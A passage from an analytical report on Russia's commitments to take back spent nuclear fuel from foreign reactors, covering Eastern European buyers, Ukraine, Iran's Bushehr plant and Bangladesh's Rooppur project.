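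The storage pool was only a third full at the time, so the obstacle was money, not space. Lebed's deputy complained that Ukraine had been settling its debts in vegetable oil and other food. Paying this way left Ukraine poorly placed to insist on the exact terms of its contract. But the contract was with Minatom, and Lebed, the governor who refused the fuel, was not a party to it. Fuel from Zaporizhzhia was arriving again by 2002.

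### The 2001 law

On 10 July 2001 President Putin signed three laws that reopened Russia to spent fuel from any country. One amended Article 50 to separate spent fuel from radioactive waste, another amended the law on atomic energy, and the third dealt with spending on contaminated regions. Opponents had submitted more than 2.5 million signatures in October 2000 to force a referendum, but the authorities rejected about 800,000 of them, many for faults such as a wrongly abbreviated street name, which left too few. Chuen explains that under the new rules the owner of the fuel keeps title to the waste from reprocessing, but that the law does not expressly forbid Russia from storing the fuel forever.

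The new customers didn't come. In 2002 Russia received seven trainloads of spent fuel from foreign power stations, about 209 tonnes, all from old customers with Soviet reactors. Six came from Ukraine and one from Bulgaria. Russia might not have been able to handle many more. According to Dmitriev, the Zheleznogorsk pool was by then 57 per cent full, and Russia's own reactors needed the rest. If foreign fuel took the space, Russian plants could run out of room for their own and have to shut down. A supplier in that position has a strong reason to put its domestic fuel first, even if it has promised to take fuel back from abroad.

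### What the buyers did

Finland was the only buyer to end the arrangement without pressure from Russia. Sending spent fuel to Mayak had suited it well, and in the 1970s nobody there seems to have worried much about what happened to the fuel afterwards. Vuorinen told Kaijser and Högselius that the Finnish authorities hadn't seen it as their problem. By the early 1990s many Finns thought it was, and there were heated protests. In 1994 parliament amended the Nuclear Energy Act to ban the export of nuclear waste, with an exemption for Loviisa until the end of 1996. The last train carrying spent fuel left in December 1996. Kaijser and Högselius think the motive for the ban was mainly ethical. Russia kept to the old terms almost to the end, and agreed to keep the waste from the 1995 shipment even though Decree 773 was by then in force. IVO and TVO had meanwhile set up Posiva, the company responsible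 for Finland's repository.

Czechoslovakia's break-up in 1993 left Czech spent fuel in a foreign country. Fuel from the Dukovany plant, in the Czech half, had never gone directly to Russia. It went to a store at Bohunice, in the Slovak half, where it took the space freed when Slovak fuel was shipped to Mayak. After the break-up, Slovakia wanted the Czech fuel removed, and the Czechs had to build a dry store at Dukovany in a hurry.

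Hungary wanted to keep returning its spent fuel because the pool at its Paks plant was dangerously close to full in 1994 and it had no large store elsewhere. The train now had to cross an independent Ukraine, so Hungary signed a transit agreement with Russia and Ukraine in 1993. A contract followed in August 1994 and the first shipment in January 1995, at $10 million per shipment. The contract let Mayak bury the waste, although Russian law forbade it. That same year Russia signalled that it would stop imports, and Hungary rushed to build a dry store. András Perger, of the Hungarian group Energiaklub, thinks the new rule on returning waste and the rising price may both have contributed to the end of the shipments.

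On 29 April 2004, two days before it joined the European Union, Hungary signed a protocol with Russia to their 1966 agreement. Ozharovsky (2013) quotes its second article, under which Hungary "delivers, and the Russian Side accepts" all Russian-made assemblies used at Paks, after at least five years of cooling in Hungary. This is a proper take-back clause because it obliges Hungary to deliver the fuel and Russia to accept it. The word "all" mattered because thirty assemblies had overheated and broken up in a cleaning tank at Paks a year earlier, and Hungary badly wanted to be rid of them. In January 2013 its regulator said it expected the damaged fuel to go to Russia in 2014. Perger called the plan irresponsible towards the people living around the Russian plants. Hungary already had a store for its intact fuel that was designed to last 50 years.

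Bulgaria held out until its spent fuel pools were nearly full, then renewed its contract in November 1997. In September 1998 a train of eight wagons left Kozloduy with 240 fuel assemblies. Bulgaria paid $640 a kilogram, or $18.7 million for the load, plus insurance and transit, for a service that had been free ten years earlier. Moldova's parliament objected and allowed only one train through. The breakaway region of Transnistria also had to agree, and Bulgaria began asking Romania about another route. The Russian minister was already talking of charging $1,000 a kilogram. Without further shipments Bulgaria would have run out of storage by 2001, so it could hardly threaten to keep the fuel.

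### Ukraine and the waste that has not come back

Ukraine had the most to lose when the new Russian law halted all its spent fuel shipments in 1992. Most of the fuel already in the Zheleznogorsk pool was Ukrainian. Ukraine's government warned that the Zaporizhzhia plant would have to close within a year unless it found more storage, and the plant ordered dry casks from an American company. Shipments from other plants resumed under new contracts, and Rosatom told Bellona (2018) that it was holding 3,360 tonnes of Ukrainian spent fuel. At 9 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, that fuel contains about 30 tonnes of plutonium.

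By then Ukraine was paying Russia about $200 million a year. If it was still sending roughly the 167 tonnes it sent in 2002, it was paying around $1,200 a kilogram, more than four times the price Lebed had thought too low. Ukraine was also due to get the waste back. UNIAN's *Ukraine to build repository for products of nuclear fuel reprocessing returning from Russia* put the cost of a store for it at 389 million hryvnias in mid-2017 prices, which was roughly $15 million, or about a month of Ukraine's payments to Russia.

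The contracts were running out in 2018, but Rosatom said it had not yet reprocessed the fuel and did not expect to return any waste before 2025. Ukraine chose to keep its later fuel at home. It began building a central dry store in the Chernobyl exclusion zone in 2017 and stopped shipments to Russia in 2021. World Nuclear News' *Operation approaches for Ukraine's used fuel store* reported that waste returned from Russia would also go there. The first fuel was due in early 2022, but the Russian invasion delayed it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Ukraine commissions first consolidated interim storage facility for spent fuel*. Trial operation began in 2023.

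In April 2022, two months into the full-scale war, Petro Kotyn, the head of Ukraine's nuclear company Energoatom, said that the waste from Ukraine's spent fuel would probably stay in Russia. He acknowledged that the contract was said to require Ukraine to take the waste back from 2024, but called leaving it in Russia "a form of compensation" (Interfax, *Energoatom proposes that radioactive waste from spent nuclear fuel be left in Russia*, 2022). There has been no public sign of a return since, and much of the material may still be intact spent fuel in a Siberian pool.

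Ukraine may escape the worst term of its contracts because of a war, an outcome that nobody could write into a clause. The plutonium is at least still in a country that already has nuclear weapons.

Moscow honoured its duty to accept spent fuel while it controlled both ends of the railway line and could absorb the cost. Once it had to deal with independent buyers and answer to its own parliament, regions and accountants, the duty became an offer whose terms Russia could revise. Russia rarely refused outright, and it went on taking fuel from Bulgaria and Ukraine for many years. But none of the buyers seems to have had a way to hold it to the original price or to the promise that the waste would stay in Russia. Their only real protection was another place to put the fuel, which most of them began building after the terms had changed.

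## Bushehr: a duty to return that has not been carried out

Bulgaria and Hungary wanted Russia to take their spent fuel and worried that it would refuse, but Iran was reluctant to give up the fuel from its Bushehr reactor on the Gulf coast. Russia withheld fresh fuel to get a written promise that Iran would return the spent fuel. Iran gave that promise in 2005, ten years after Russia had agreed to finish the reactor. About 210 tonnes of spent fuel were still at the plant in March 2026.

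### A sale without a return clause

Kraftwerk Union, a West German company, began building Bushehr in 1975 and stopped after the 1979 revolution. Bombing during the Iran–Iraq war badly damaged the unfinished plant. Russia's involvement rests on an August 1992 intergovernmental agreement. Article 5 commits Russian organisations to supply finished fuel assemblies throughout the plant's operating life. Under Article 9, Iran may not reprocess Russian nuclear material or send it abroad unless the two sides agree. The 1992 agreement therefore gave Russia a right of consent, but it did not oblige either side to move the spent fuel.

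In January 1995 Russia and Iran signed the contract to complete the first unit, which became a VVER-1000. The head of Minatom also signed a protocol that left fuel supply to a later agreement on terms and price. Iran Watch's translation, *Protocol of Negotiations Between Iran and Russia, Signed by Mikhailov and Amrollakhi* (1995), was made from a copy with some lines missing. It doesn't mention spent fuel, but it includes a plan to negotiate a contract for a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, so the ministry can't have been very worried about an Iranian bomb.

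Russian officials nevertheless told Washington, and later their own public, that the spent fuel would go to Russia. In June 2002 the nuclear minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, announced on television that Iran had agreed to this. The same month, journalists obtained a confidential paper that his ministry, Minatom, had written for the Kremlin. Dawn's *Iran's N-waste stirs fear* (2002), a Guardian reprint, quotes the ministry's admission that spent fuel management "is absent in the agreement" and that negotiations were continuing. Bellona also saw the paper and cited Russian news reports that the leak had forced Rumyantsev to admit this. The paper is good evidence because Minatom was reporting to its own government and had no reason to understate what it had achieved.

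### Fresh fuel as leverage

The United States had wanted Russia to abandon the project. By July 2002, American officials were saying they would stop objecting in public if Russia took steps to reduce the risk, such as requiring the return of the spent fuel, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*. The Bush administration also wanted Russia to supply fuel only if Iran concluded an additional protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Moscow hinted that it might impose this condition, but it is unclear how firmly it tied the fuel supply to the protocol.

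Minatom had a business reason to listen, because the United States had a veto over most of the foreign spent fuel that Minatom hoped to import. The leaked papers include a complaint that Washington had long refused to agree to such imports unless Russia gave up its nuclear cooperation with Iran.

Russia could put pressure on Iran because Bushehr needed fuel assemblies that Iran could not yet make. Kucia reports in *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement* that by the end of 2002 Russia was refusing to send any until the two sides had settled the terms for returning the spent fuel. That December Rumyantsev concluded an agreement in Iran but left without signing it, because other Russian ministries had to approve it first. He hoped to sign within a month, but it took twenty-six months.

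Iran at first rejected the clause outright, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and it could hold out while the plant was unfinished. In late 2002 the builders still expected to start the reactor by the end of 2003. By early 2005 the start date had slipped to late 2006, and the fuel had to arrive only about six months before that. When Rumyantsev and the Iranian vice president, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, signed at the plant on 27 February 2005, Iran was still more than a year from needing the fuel. Russia had used the prospect of an idle reactor to get Iran's promise to return the spent fuel, before Iran had lost any electricity.

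The timing also helped Russia because no fuel had yet left the country. Once the first core was in Iran, Russia could have withheld only the later loads. Iran resented the added duty because the reactor was already under contract and it had thought the deal complete. But the duty to return the fuel came with the sale of the fuel itself, which makes the protocol a take-back clause.

In September 2006, after the signing, the two sides agreed on a new schedule under which Russia would deliver the fresh fuel by March 2007. Kerr reports in *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor* that American and European officials thought Russia was slowing the project to press Iran over its uranium enrichment. Sergei Kiriyenko, by then head of the Russian nuclear agency, denied any connection, and Aghazadeh blamed technical problems and an incompetent contractor. If the Western officials were right,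 Russia was using its control of the fresh fuel for a purpose that mattered more to it than the return of the spent fuel, which Iran had already promised. The reactor joined the grid in 2011.

### Who would pay

Iran expected Russia to pay for the spent fuel. In April 2003 Rumyantsev told reporters that the Iranians considered the fuel their property once they had bought it, that Russia agreed, and that it "will have to pay for the irradiated fuel". Kudrik (2003), in *Russia to buy back spent nuclear fuel burnt in Iranian reactor*, found this odd, since most countries would be delighted to have a supplier take their spent fuel for good. Kudrik suggested that Minatom had either mismanaged its contracts or left Iran sure that Minatom would have to accept whatever terms Iran offered. The second explanation is more convincing, because Minatom had publicly promised that the fuel would leave Iran,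 which allowed Iran to demand payment for returning it.

Accounts of the 2005 deal conflict on who would pay for the return. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Iranians would finance it and that it would take place in around ten years. Digges (2005), writing for Bellona at the signing, reported that the two sides still disagreed about who should pay, and that both governments called the timing and costs confidential. Both reports could be true if the contract charged Iran for part of the work, such as transport, and left the rest for later.

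The fees for returning spent fuel were modest by the standards of the nuclear trade. At the $640 to roughly $1,200 a kilogram that Bulgaria and Ukraine paid, the owner of a VVER-1000 that discharges 20 tonnes a year would pay $13 million to $24 million a year, plus transport. The contract to finish Bushehr was worth at least $800 million. A dispute over money could easily delay the first shipment, but it is unlikely to explain many years without one.

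### What the protocol fixes and what it leaves open

The protocol adds one sentence to Article 5 of the 1992 agreement, under which Iran "shall transfer" the plant's spent fuel and Russia "shall accept" it. In FAOLEX's translation, the transfer comes "after technological conservation thereof at the storage facilities of the nuclear power plant", which presumably means after cooling in the pool. Russia is to take the fuel "for provisional technological storage with subsequent recycling". The table compares this sentence and the rest of the agreement with the eight terms of a take-back clause.

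| Term | In the published treaty texts | Left to contracts, or not public |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to return | Yes, for the plant's spent fuel | Shipping arrangements |
| Duty to accept | Yes | Shipping arrangements |
| Ownership | No provision | Rumyantsev called the fuel Iranian property in 2003 |
| Event that makes return due | Storage at the plant | The length of cooling |
| Deadline | None | Confidential |
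| Who pays | No specific provision | Confidential, and in dispute in 2005 |
| Products of reprocessing | No provision | Whether any waste goes back to Iran |
| Remedy for breach | Consultation between the two governments | Any penalties in the contracts |

The treaty texts state clearly who must do what but are vague about nearly everything else. This is partly deliberate, since Article 6 of the 1992 agreement leaves the terms of performance to contracts between the two countries' organisations. The article also requires Iranian organisations to pay for Russian deliveries, work and services in convertible currency. If taking the spent fuel is a Russian service, this suggests that Iran pays. If Russia is buying Iranian property, as Rumyantsev described it, the article gives no guidance on payment.

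The missing cooling period matters because Russian officials were giving different estimates of it within a month of the signing, and the published text provides no way of choosing between them. A Russian government expert told Arms Control Today in March 2005 that the first fuel could be sent back to Russia, to the storage pool at Zheleznogorsk, in 2011 at the earliest. That estimate allowed two years for cooling, but other Russian officials had told the Americans that the fuel would have to stay in Iran for three to five.

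The provision on disputes is weak too. Under Article 13 the two sides consult and try to settle their differences, but there is no arbitrator or penalty. Putin assured Bush that Russia would stop helping Iran if the fuel did not come back, but Iran was not a party to that promise.

### Fuel from after the first ten years

The 2005 supply deal was for ten years, which raises the question of whether Iran must also return fuel that it received later. The treaty texts suggest that it must. The original sentence of Article 5 covers fuel for the plant's whole operating life, and the sentence added in 2005 covers the plant's spent fuel with no limit of time. (Read literally, it would even cover fuel made in Iran, though the rest of the article concerns Russian supplies.)

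There are two reasons for caution. First, Kucia describes the December 2002 draft as covering spent fuel from the next ten years, so the negotiators may have intended a shorter period. Second, a treaty duty without a current contract has no agreed price or schedule. If the ten years ran from the start of operation in 2011, the first contract expired around 2021, and the return of later fuel depends on commercial terms that neither side has published.

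Rosatom has treated the duty as a lasting one. In April 2015, as world powers and Iran were settling the outline of a wider nuclear deal, a Rosatom spokesman said that "all worries were gone" after the 2005 protocol was signed, according to TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements*. The spokesman said the reason for the protocol was that Iranian specialists might otherwise learn to extract the plutonium. TASS added that Russia would also take back spent fuel from eight further reactors it had agreed in November 2014 to build in Iran. FAOLEX's summary of the protocol on those reactors mentions Russian fuel for their whole operating life but not its return, so the promise may be in a subordinate contract.

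### The 210 tonnes

On 3 March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said that there were 72 tonnes of fuel in the Bushehr reactor and 210 tonnes of spent fuel at the site. RANE, a risk-analysis company, relayed the figures from the Interfax news agency. Likhachev was warning that a strike on the plant could cause a regional catastrophe, but his spent-fuel figure is also the best public evidence of how much take-back has happened at Bushehr.

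Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American research group, wrote in April 2026 that Russia had promised to remove the spent fuel and "never did". Gorchakov, an analyst at Bellona, reached much the same view in The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* by estimating how much spent fuel a VVER-1000 would have produced since 2011. The total roughly matched the 210 tonnes. If Russia had taken away a large share, the pool would hold much less.

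The usual discharge rate supports this. At 20 tonnes a year, 210 tonnes is ten or eleven years of spent fuel. The plant had a slow start. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* reports that the operators unloaded the fuel after only two months, apparently because of metal fragments in the cooling water, and restarted the reactor that December. Iran took control of the plant in September 2013. Regular refuelling from about 2014 or 2015 would produce roughly the tonnage Likhachev gave. The comparison is too coarse to rule out one small shipment, but there is no public sign of one.

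Some of this fuel was still too hot to transport. The amount that could have left by March 2026 depends on the cooling period and on how fast the stock built up. The estimates below assume that no spent fuel has ever left and that the reactor discharged fuel at a steady rate in the last few years.

| Assumed discharge | Cooled for at least 3 years | Cooled for at least 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 tonnes a year (210 tonnes spread evenly since 2011) | about 165 tonnes | about 140 tonnes |
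| 20 tonnes a year (the usual rate for a VVER-1000) | 150 tonnes | 110 tonnes |
| 24 tonnes a year (a third of the core) | about 140 tonnes | 90 tonnes |

The middle row is the most plausible. Sokolski proposes shipping the fuel out after 36 months. By that standard, about 150 tonnes, or some 70 per cent of the stock, was ready to ship. Even if the fuel had to cool for five years, the longest period Russian officials mentioned in 2005, about half the stock was ready. The 150 tonnes contained about 1,350 kilograms of plutonium, at 9 kilograms a tonne, or nearly 170 significant quantities.

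Moving 150 tonnes of spent fuel would have been manageable. Finland sent 280 tonnes to Mayak in 13 shipments, so this would have taken about seven of the same size, although the journey from the Gulf is longer and harder than the one from Loviisa.

### Why the fuel has stayed

Neither Rosatom nor Iran's atomic energy organisation seems to have explained publicly why the fuel is still there. Cooling accounts for the early years. The Russian expert's 2005 timetable allowed four to five years between the reactor's start and the first return, and the longer cooling periods could add as many as three more. Counting from 2011, the first shipment could have left between 2015 and 2019, so something other than cooling must explain the delay since then.

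A lack of storage space in Russia could explain why the spent fuel has not been returned, but this is unlikely. The whole stock at Bushehr equals about 6 per cent of the amount of Ukrainian fuel that Rosatom was holding in 2018, and Ukraine has since stopped sending more.

The price may still be in dispute. A buyer that considers the fuel its property and wants payment for it has little reason to hurry, and a supplier that expects a fee has little reason to collect the fuel before the buyer agrees to pay. They could put off the first shipment each year without breaking off the arrangement or admitting a breach, and because no deadline has been published, the delay would not be obvious to outsiders.

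Russia's commercial interests probably also made it less willing to enforce the duty. The obvious way to do so was to withhold the next load of fresh fuel, as it had withheld the first. But by 2014 Russia had a contract for two more reactors at Bushehr, worth about $10 billion and paid for entirely by Iran. In September 2025 it signed an agreement for four more at Sirik, on the Strait of Hormuz, at an estimated $25 billion. Shutting down Iran's only power reactor would have put this business at risk. The plant was also already running by the late 2010s, whereas before 2005 it could not start without Russian fuel and Washington was pressing Russia to insist on the return of spent fuel.

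Outside pressure had also eased. The framework that Iran and the world powers announced in April 2015 included an Iranian promise not to reprocess spent fuel, and inspectors visited Bushehr regularly. While the inspections lasted, other governments could reasonably think the plutonium was safe where it was, but removing the fuel would have protected against the day inspections stopped.

### The war of 2026

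The war made removing the spent fuel much harder. On its first day, 28 February 2026, an attack was reported a few hundred metres from the plant, and Iran reported three more projectiles landing nearby in March. Rosatom immediately evacuated 94 people, mostly employees' children and non-essential staff, leaving 639 Russians at the site. It evacuated another 150 by 12 March and 163 on 25 March. A final group of more than 200 left in April, according to The Insider. By then, incidents near the plant had killed a worker (World Nuclear Association, 2026).

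Accounts differ on whether the reactor is running. In late March, Likhachev said it was still running and that Iran had no plans to shut it down. In early April, Sokolski wrote in *Blocking Iran's Other Option* (2026) that it was in cold shutdown. Both could be correct if Iran shut it down in between.

A ceasefire in April did not last. Al Jazeera's *Satellite images show damage inside Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026) compares images from 7 and 12 July and identifies new impact scars inside the complex after American strikes. In August the first five Russian engineers returned, bringing the number of Russian specialists there to 25, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that by late September 80 were working on the second and third units, and six more had come for a planned maintenance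 shutdown of the first. Operators usually refuel during such a shutdown, which would add about another 20 tonnes of spent fuel to the pool.

The first shipments of spent fuel could have left Bushehr in the years before the war, so the war explains only the more recent delay. Loading casks at a plant under bombardment would be too dangerous, and a few dozen specialists with other work to do are not enough to run a removal campaign.

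The war has not ended the legal duty to return the fuel. Under Article 10 of the 1992 agreement, if war disrupts the work, the two governments must consult immediately and agree how to limit the damage. The agreement stays in force until both sides have met their obligations, so Iran still has to hand over the fuel and Russia still has to accept it.

The strikes also showed that delaying returns creates a safety risk that has little to do with weapons. Gorchakov considers Bushehr the most dangerous site in Iran to attack, because of its nuclear material and especially its running reactor, and thinks a radioactive release could reach neighbouring countries. Prompt returns would have left much less spent fuel at risk from the strikes, although the reactor would still have been there.

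### The argument over the plutonium

Sokolski's article started a dispute about whether the stock matters for weapons. He multiplies the heat the reactor has produced over its life, 7,851,750 megawatt-days according to IAEA data, by an assumed 0.25 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. This gives about 1,960 kilograms, which he rounds to 2,000. For the first load of fuel, which was less enriched and came out early, he uses 0.4 grams, which raises the total to roughly 2,100 kilograms. At 10 kilograms a bomb, that is enough for more than 200 bombs.

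The total is about right, since 210 tonnes of spent fuel at 9 kilograms of plutonium a tonne would contain about 1,900 kilograms. Sokolski's method counts all the plutonium the reactor has made, including that in the 72 tonnes of fuel still in the core, so the figure for the pool alone should be somewhat lower. In 2003 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress that five to six years of operation could give Iran material for over 80 weapons, or about 15 a year. Sokolski's figure, spread over the years since 2011, gives about the same annual rate.

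Sokolski's critics doubt that Iran could or would use the plutonium. Sasan Karimi, who teaches at the University of Tehran, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the risk from Bushehr has been exaggerated, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards* (2026). In his reply, NPEC's *Closing The Bulletin debate on Iran's plutonium problem*, Sokolski points out that the Iranian government runs Karimi's university, which may be a reason to read Karimi carefully but doesn't rebut his argument.

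Gorchakov, who has no such tie, also thinks military use is highly unlikely. He argues that plutonium from power reactors is poorly suited to weapons, that Iran would need a complex reprocessing plant, and that the IAEA accounts for the fuel. On the first point, Sokolski cites the US Department of Energy's conclusion in the 1990s that all reactor-grade plutonium is usable in weapons. Both claims can be true, because plutonium that is poorly suited to a bomb can still work in one. A government with a better option would use that instead, which is why Iran's enriched uranium has worried other countries more. But according to Sokolski, the IAEA believes much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is now under rubble, while the spent fuel is above ground in a pool.

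The strongest objection is that Iran would need a reprocessing plant. It had no known plant in 2005, though it had carried out related experiments. Sokolski believes Iran could build a small one quickly, but he concedes that nobody outside Iran knows whether it has all the facilities it would need. His figure of 200 bombs is therefore an estimate of the material available, not of how many weapons Iran could make or how soon.

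Gorchakov's point about inspections was stronger before the war. He notes that Iran still allowed the IAEA some access to Bushehr after the attacks of June 2025, but Sokolski wrote in April 2026 that inspectors had last been there on 27 August 2025. Even in normal times, they came only every 90 days to check the cameras, which is as long as the IAEA's longest estimate of the time needed to turn such plutonium into weapon components. Sokolski wants cameras that send pictures to inspectors every few minutes. Iran has refused these at Bushehr, but he argues, according to ExchangeMonitor, that it accepted similar monitoring at its Natanz enrichment plant.

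There is a case for removing the fuel even if the figure of 200 bombs is wrong. Even on Karimi and Gorchakov's view, removal would bring a small security benefit at a modest price and carry out what the two governments agreed in 2005. It is urgent if Sokolski is right. He proposes that Saudi Arabia or another Gulf state pay for regular shipments to Russia, which would avoid the old dispute over payment. The Gulf states have their own reason to contribute, because a radioactive release from Bushehr could reach them.

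Diplomats have so far concentrated on uranium. Schiff (2026) argues in *Addressing Iran's Plutonium Pathway* that a lasting settlement must also prevent Iran from using plutonium from Bushehr. The paper points out that the Islamabad memorandum of June 2026, which came out of talks between Washington and Tehran, did not cover the reprocessing of spent fuel.

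## Rooppur: return agreed before there was fuel to return

Unlike Iran, which accepted the return of its spent fuel under pressure, Bangladesh wanted its fuel sent back from the start. Rosatom is building the country's first nuclear plant, with two VVER-1200 reactors, at Rooppur on the Ganges, about 160 kilometres from Dhaka. The two governments signed an agreement on returning the spent fuel in August 2017, three months before construction began and nine years before the first reactor started up. Because they shared an aim and had plenty of time, Rooppur is a fair test of how much a buyer and a supplier can settle in advance.

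### From a conversation to an agreement

The promise goes back to a 2010 discussion between Putin and Sheikh Hasina, then Bangladesh's prime minister. They understood that the fuel would go back to Russia for recycling, according to *All confusion on spent fuel issue removed, claims Minister* (Begum, 2016), a report in Dhaka's Daily Observer. An early agreement between Rosatom and the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission also listed taking back spent fuel among Rosatom's services, The Moscow Times reported in *Rosatom to help Bangladesh build nuclear power plants*.

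Accounts differ on whether the intergovernmental agreement of November 2011, under which Russia is building the plant, commits Russia to taking back the spent fuel. Topychkanov (2017), in *Why the Bangladeshi Public Has Concerns Over the Rooppur Nuclear Project*, writes that it has Russia take the fuel and transport it with its own capabilities. Bangladesh's science ministry later said only that the agreement had "mentioned" the matter. FAOLEX's summary omits spent fuel, but it is only a paragraph long. Slivyak (2011), an environmental campaigner writing for Bellona a few days after the signing, described Russia's promise as a verbal guarantee. In 2013 a Rosatom official told a seminar in Dhaka that there was no written agreement on waste management, according to The Daily Star's *Radioactive waste disposal*. Most of these accounts are consistent if the 2011 text stated the principle of return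 and left the terms for later.

Bangladesh then committed to the plant without those terms. It signed the $12.65 billion main contract in December 2015 and a Russian loan for 90 per cent of the cost in July 2016. That autumn, ministry sources told the Daily Observer that Moscow now wanted a separate agreement on importing the fuel. They called this a shift in Russia's position and expected it to make the project more expensive.

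Russia may have been following its own rules, which since 1995 had required any obligation to accept fuel from a new plant abroad to be included in an intergovernmental agreement. But the timing was poor for Bangladesh. Before December 2015 it could have refused to buy the reactors until Russia put the return terms in writing. By late 2016 it had signed for the plant and the loan, and had much less to bargain with.

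The science minister, Yeafes Osman, returned from a week in Russia that November and said there was "no confusion" about whether Russia would take the fuel, and that the two countries would sign a separate deal after more expert meetings. Officials initialled a draft at talks in Dhaka on 14 and 15 March 2017, where spent fuel was a central issue, according to Interfax's *Russia, Bangladesh approve and initial agreement on Rooppur NPP spent fuel management* (2017). Bangladesh's cabinet approved the draft on 5 June. Osman and Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 August, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

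The return agreement came after the reactor contract but before the fuel contract, which the two sides signed in late 2018, so it counts as a term agreed with the sale of the fuel. This order gave Bangladesh little advantage because it could not have threatened to buy fuel elsewhere. A 2011 agreement already required it to buy from Rosatom's subsidiary TVEL for the plant's whole operating life, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel supply contract for Bangladeshi plant*.

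### Take-back as a selling point

Osman said Bangladesh had given the contract to Russia because it was "the lone country" to offer take-back (Begum, 2016, *Russian team arrives soon to talk on spent fuel*). His ministry said Bangladesh had also signed memoranda of understanding with France, the United States and China, but had chosen Russia because of the take-back offer.

He probably overstated the promise's importance. He was answering people who doubted that Russia would take the fuel, so he had reason to stress it. Bangladesh's government had approved a Russian proposal in April 2009, a year before the conversation between Hasina and Putin, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bangladesh* (2026). Russia was also offering a 28-year loan with interest capped at 4 per cent and no principal repayments for the first ten years. For a country short of electricity and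 money, the loan may well have mattered as much as the promise to take back the spent fuel.

Bangladesh had clear reasons to want the fuel gone. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) give it an area of about 144,000 square kilometres and a 2003 population of 147 million, or roughly 1,000 people per square kilometre. Few countries would find it harder to choose a repository site. When Topychkanov attended a seminar on the plant in Dhaka in February 2017, people there feared that the fuel would stay in Bangladesh. *Nuclear waste management at Rooppur*, an article in the Dhaka newspaper The Daily Star, said that if take-back worked, the country would not have to worry about disposing of high-level waste.

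The promise remained useful to the government after it bought the plant. In *Dhaka, Moscow to ink deal on nuclear waste disposal*, Acharjee (2017) reports that the head of the company set up to run Rooppur said the 2017 agreement would protect the country from the hazard of nuclear waste. In October 2023, at the ceremony where Russia formally handed over the first fresh fuel, Hasina repeated that the spent fuel would go back to Russia, UNB reported.

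The security motive was weaker at Rooppur than at Bushehr. Bangladesh has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1982 and an additional protocol since 2001. A buyer that wants to get rid of its spent fuel hardly needs to be forced to return it, so at Rooppur the supplier's duty to accept the fuel matters more than the buyer's duty to send it back.

### What the agreement settles

The agreement's full text is hard to find in English or Russian, and most of what outsiders know comes from officials' summaries. The fullest is from the secretary of Bangladesh's science ministry, quoted in Prothom Alo's *Dhaka, Moscow ink deal on return of nuclear waste*. The secretary said the agreement provides a framework for returning the fuel to Russia for "temporary technological storage, further reprocessing and management of the product of its reprocessing".

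This is firmer than the Akkuyu wording, under which the fuel "may" go to Russia. But it is only a framework, and the two sides planned to prepare and sign commercial contracts later, according to Rosatom's statement in The Independent's *Moscow-Dhaka reach deal on nuclear waste issue* (2017). Neither side seems to have announced one since.

The summary does not make clear whether Bangladesh must take back the high-level waste, since Russia could "manage" the products of reprocessing by burying them or by sending them back. Officials have said the waste will stay in Russia. Sergey Raykov, a safety director at Rosatom, told the Daily Observer that it would take all the waste away. In October 2019 Bangladesh's cabinet secretary said that Russia would take the plant's waste and dispose of it there, according to The Daily Star's *Russia to take Rooppur nuke plant waste*. (He dated the agreement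 to March 2017, when officials had only initialled it.)

Russian law would probably allow this, because the fuel is of Russian origin. But Energy & Power (2025), a Bangladeshi magazine, points out that reprocessing waste usually goes back to the fuel's owner. According to FAOLEX, Russia's agreement with Belarus requires the returned waste to match the fuel in radioactivity, using a method the two sides must agree on before the first shipment. Given the officials' remarks, Rooppur's waste is more likely than not to stay in Russia, but a cabinet secretary's answer to reporters would be a weak assurance in 2060.

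The Belarus agreement also allows either government to withdraw on a year's notice. The summaries of the Rooppur agreement don't mention withdrawal, but if the agreement has a similar provision, Russia could end a promise meant to last for the life of the plant well before most of the fuel has left the reactors.

The cost of transport had not been settled shortly before the signing. In November 2016, an official of the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission said the coming negotiations would cover it. *BD, Russia approve draft deal on spent fuel management* (Begum, 2017) reports that in March 2017, after the initialling, an official expected to discuss it in Russia that summer. *Accord on spent fuel likely by month-end* (Begum, 2017) shows that it was still to be discussed in mid-August, two weeks before the signing. Topychkanov's reading of the 2011 agreement suggests that Russia will carry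 the fuel, but Russia could still charge Bangladesh for doing so.

At the older prices of $640 to $1,200 a kilogram that Bulgaria and Ukraine paid, Bangladesh would owe $29 million to $54 million a year for two reactors, excluding most transport costs. Over sixty years that comes to $1.7 billion to $3.2 billion, or between a seventh and a quarter of the price of the plant. If the reactors run 90 per cent of the time, it is only 0.15 to 0.28 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Bangladesh could collect that from electricity customers without much trouble if it started charging them when the plant began operating.

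Making the payments may also be difficult. In 2023, sanctions on Russia prevented payment in dollars, so Bangladesh chose to use Chinese yuan to settle $318 million it owed for the plant. A contract for returning the fuel will have to provide for payments over a much longer period.

### Forty-five tonnes a year

Russia would have to take back the fuel removed from the reactors. The operator of a VVER-1200 on a twelve-month cycle removes 42 fuel assemblies a year, each containing 534 kilograms of fuel, Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2017, citing a spokeswoman for the Russian contractor. The reactors have an initial life of 60 years, which the operator could extend by 20.

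| Period | One reactor | Two reactors |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 22.4 tonnes | 44.9 tonnes |
| 60 years at that rate | about 1,350 tonnes | about 2,690 tonnes |
| 60 years, including the whole final core | about 1,410 tonnes | about 2,820 tonnes |
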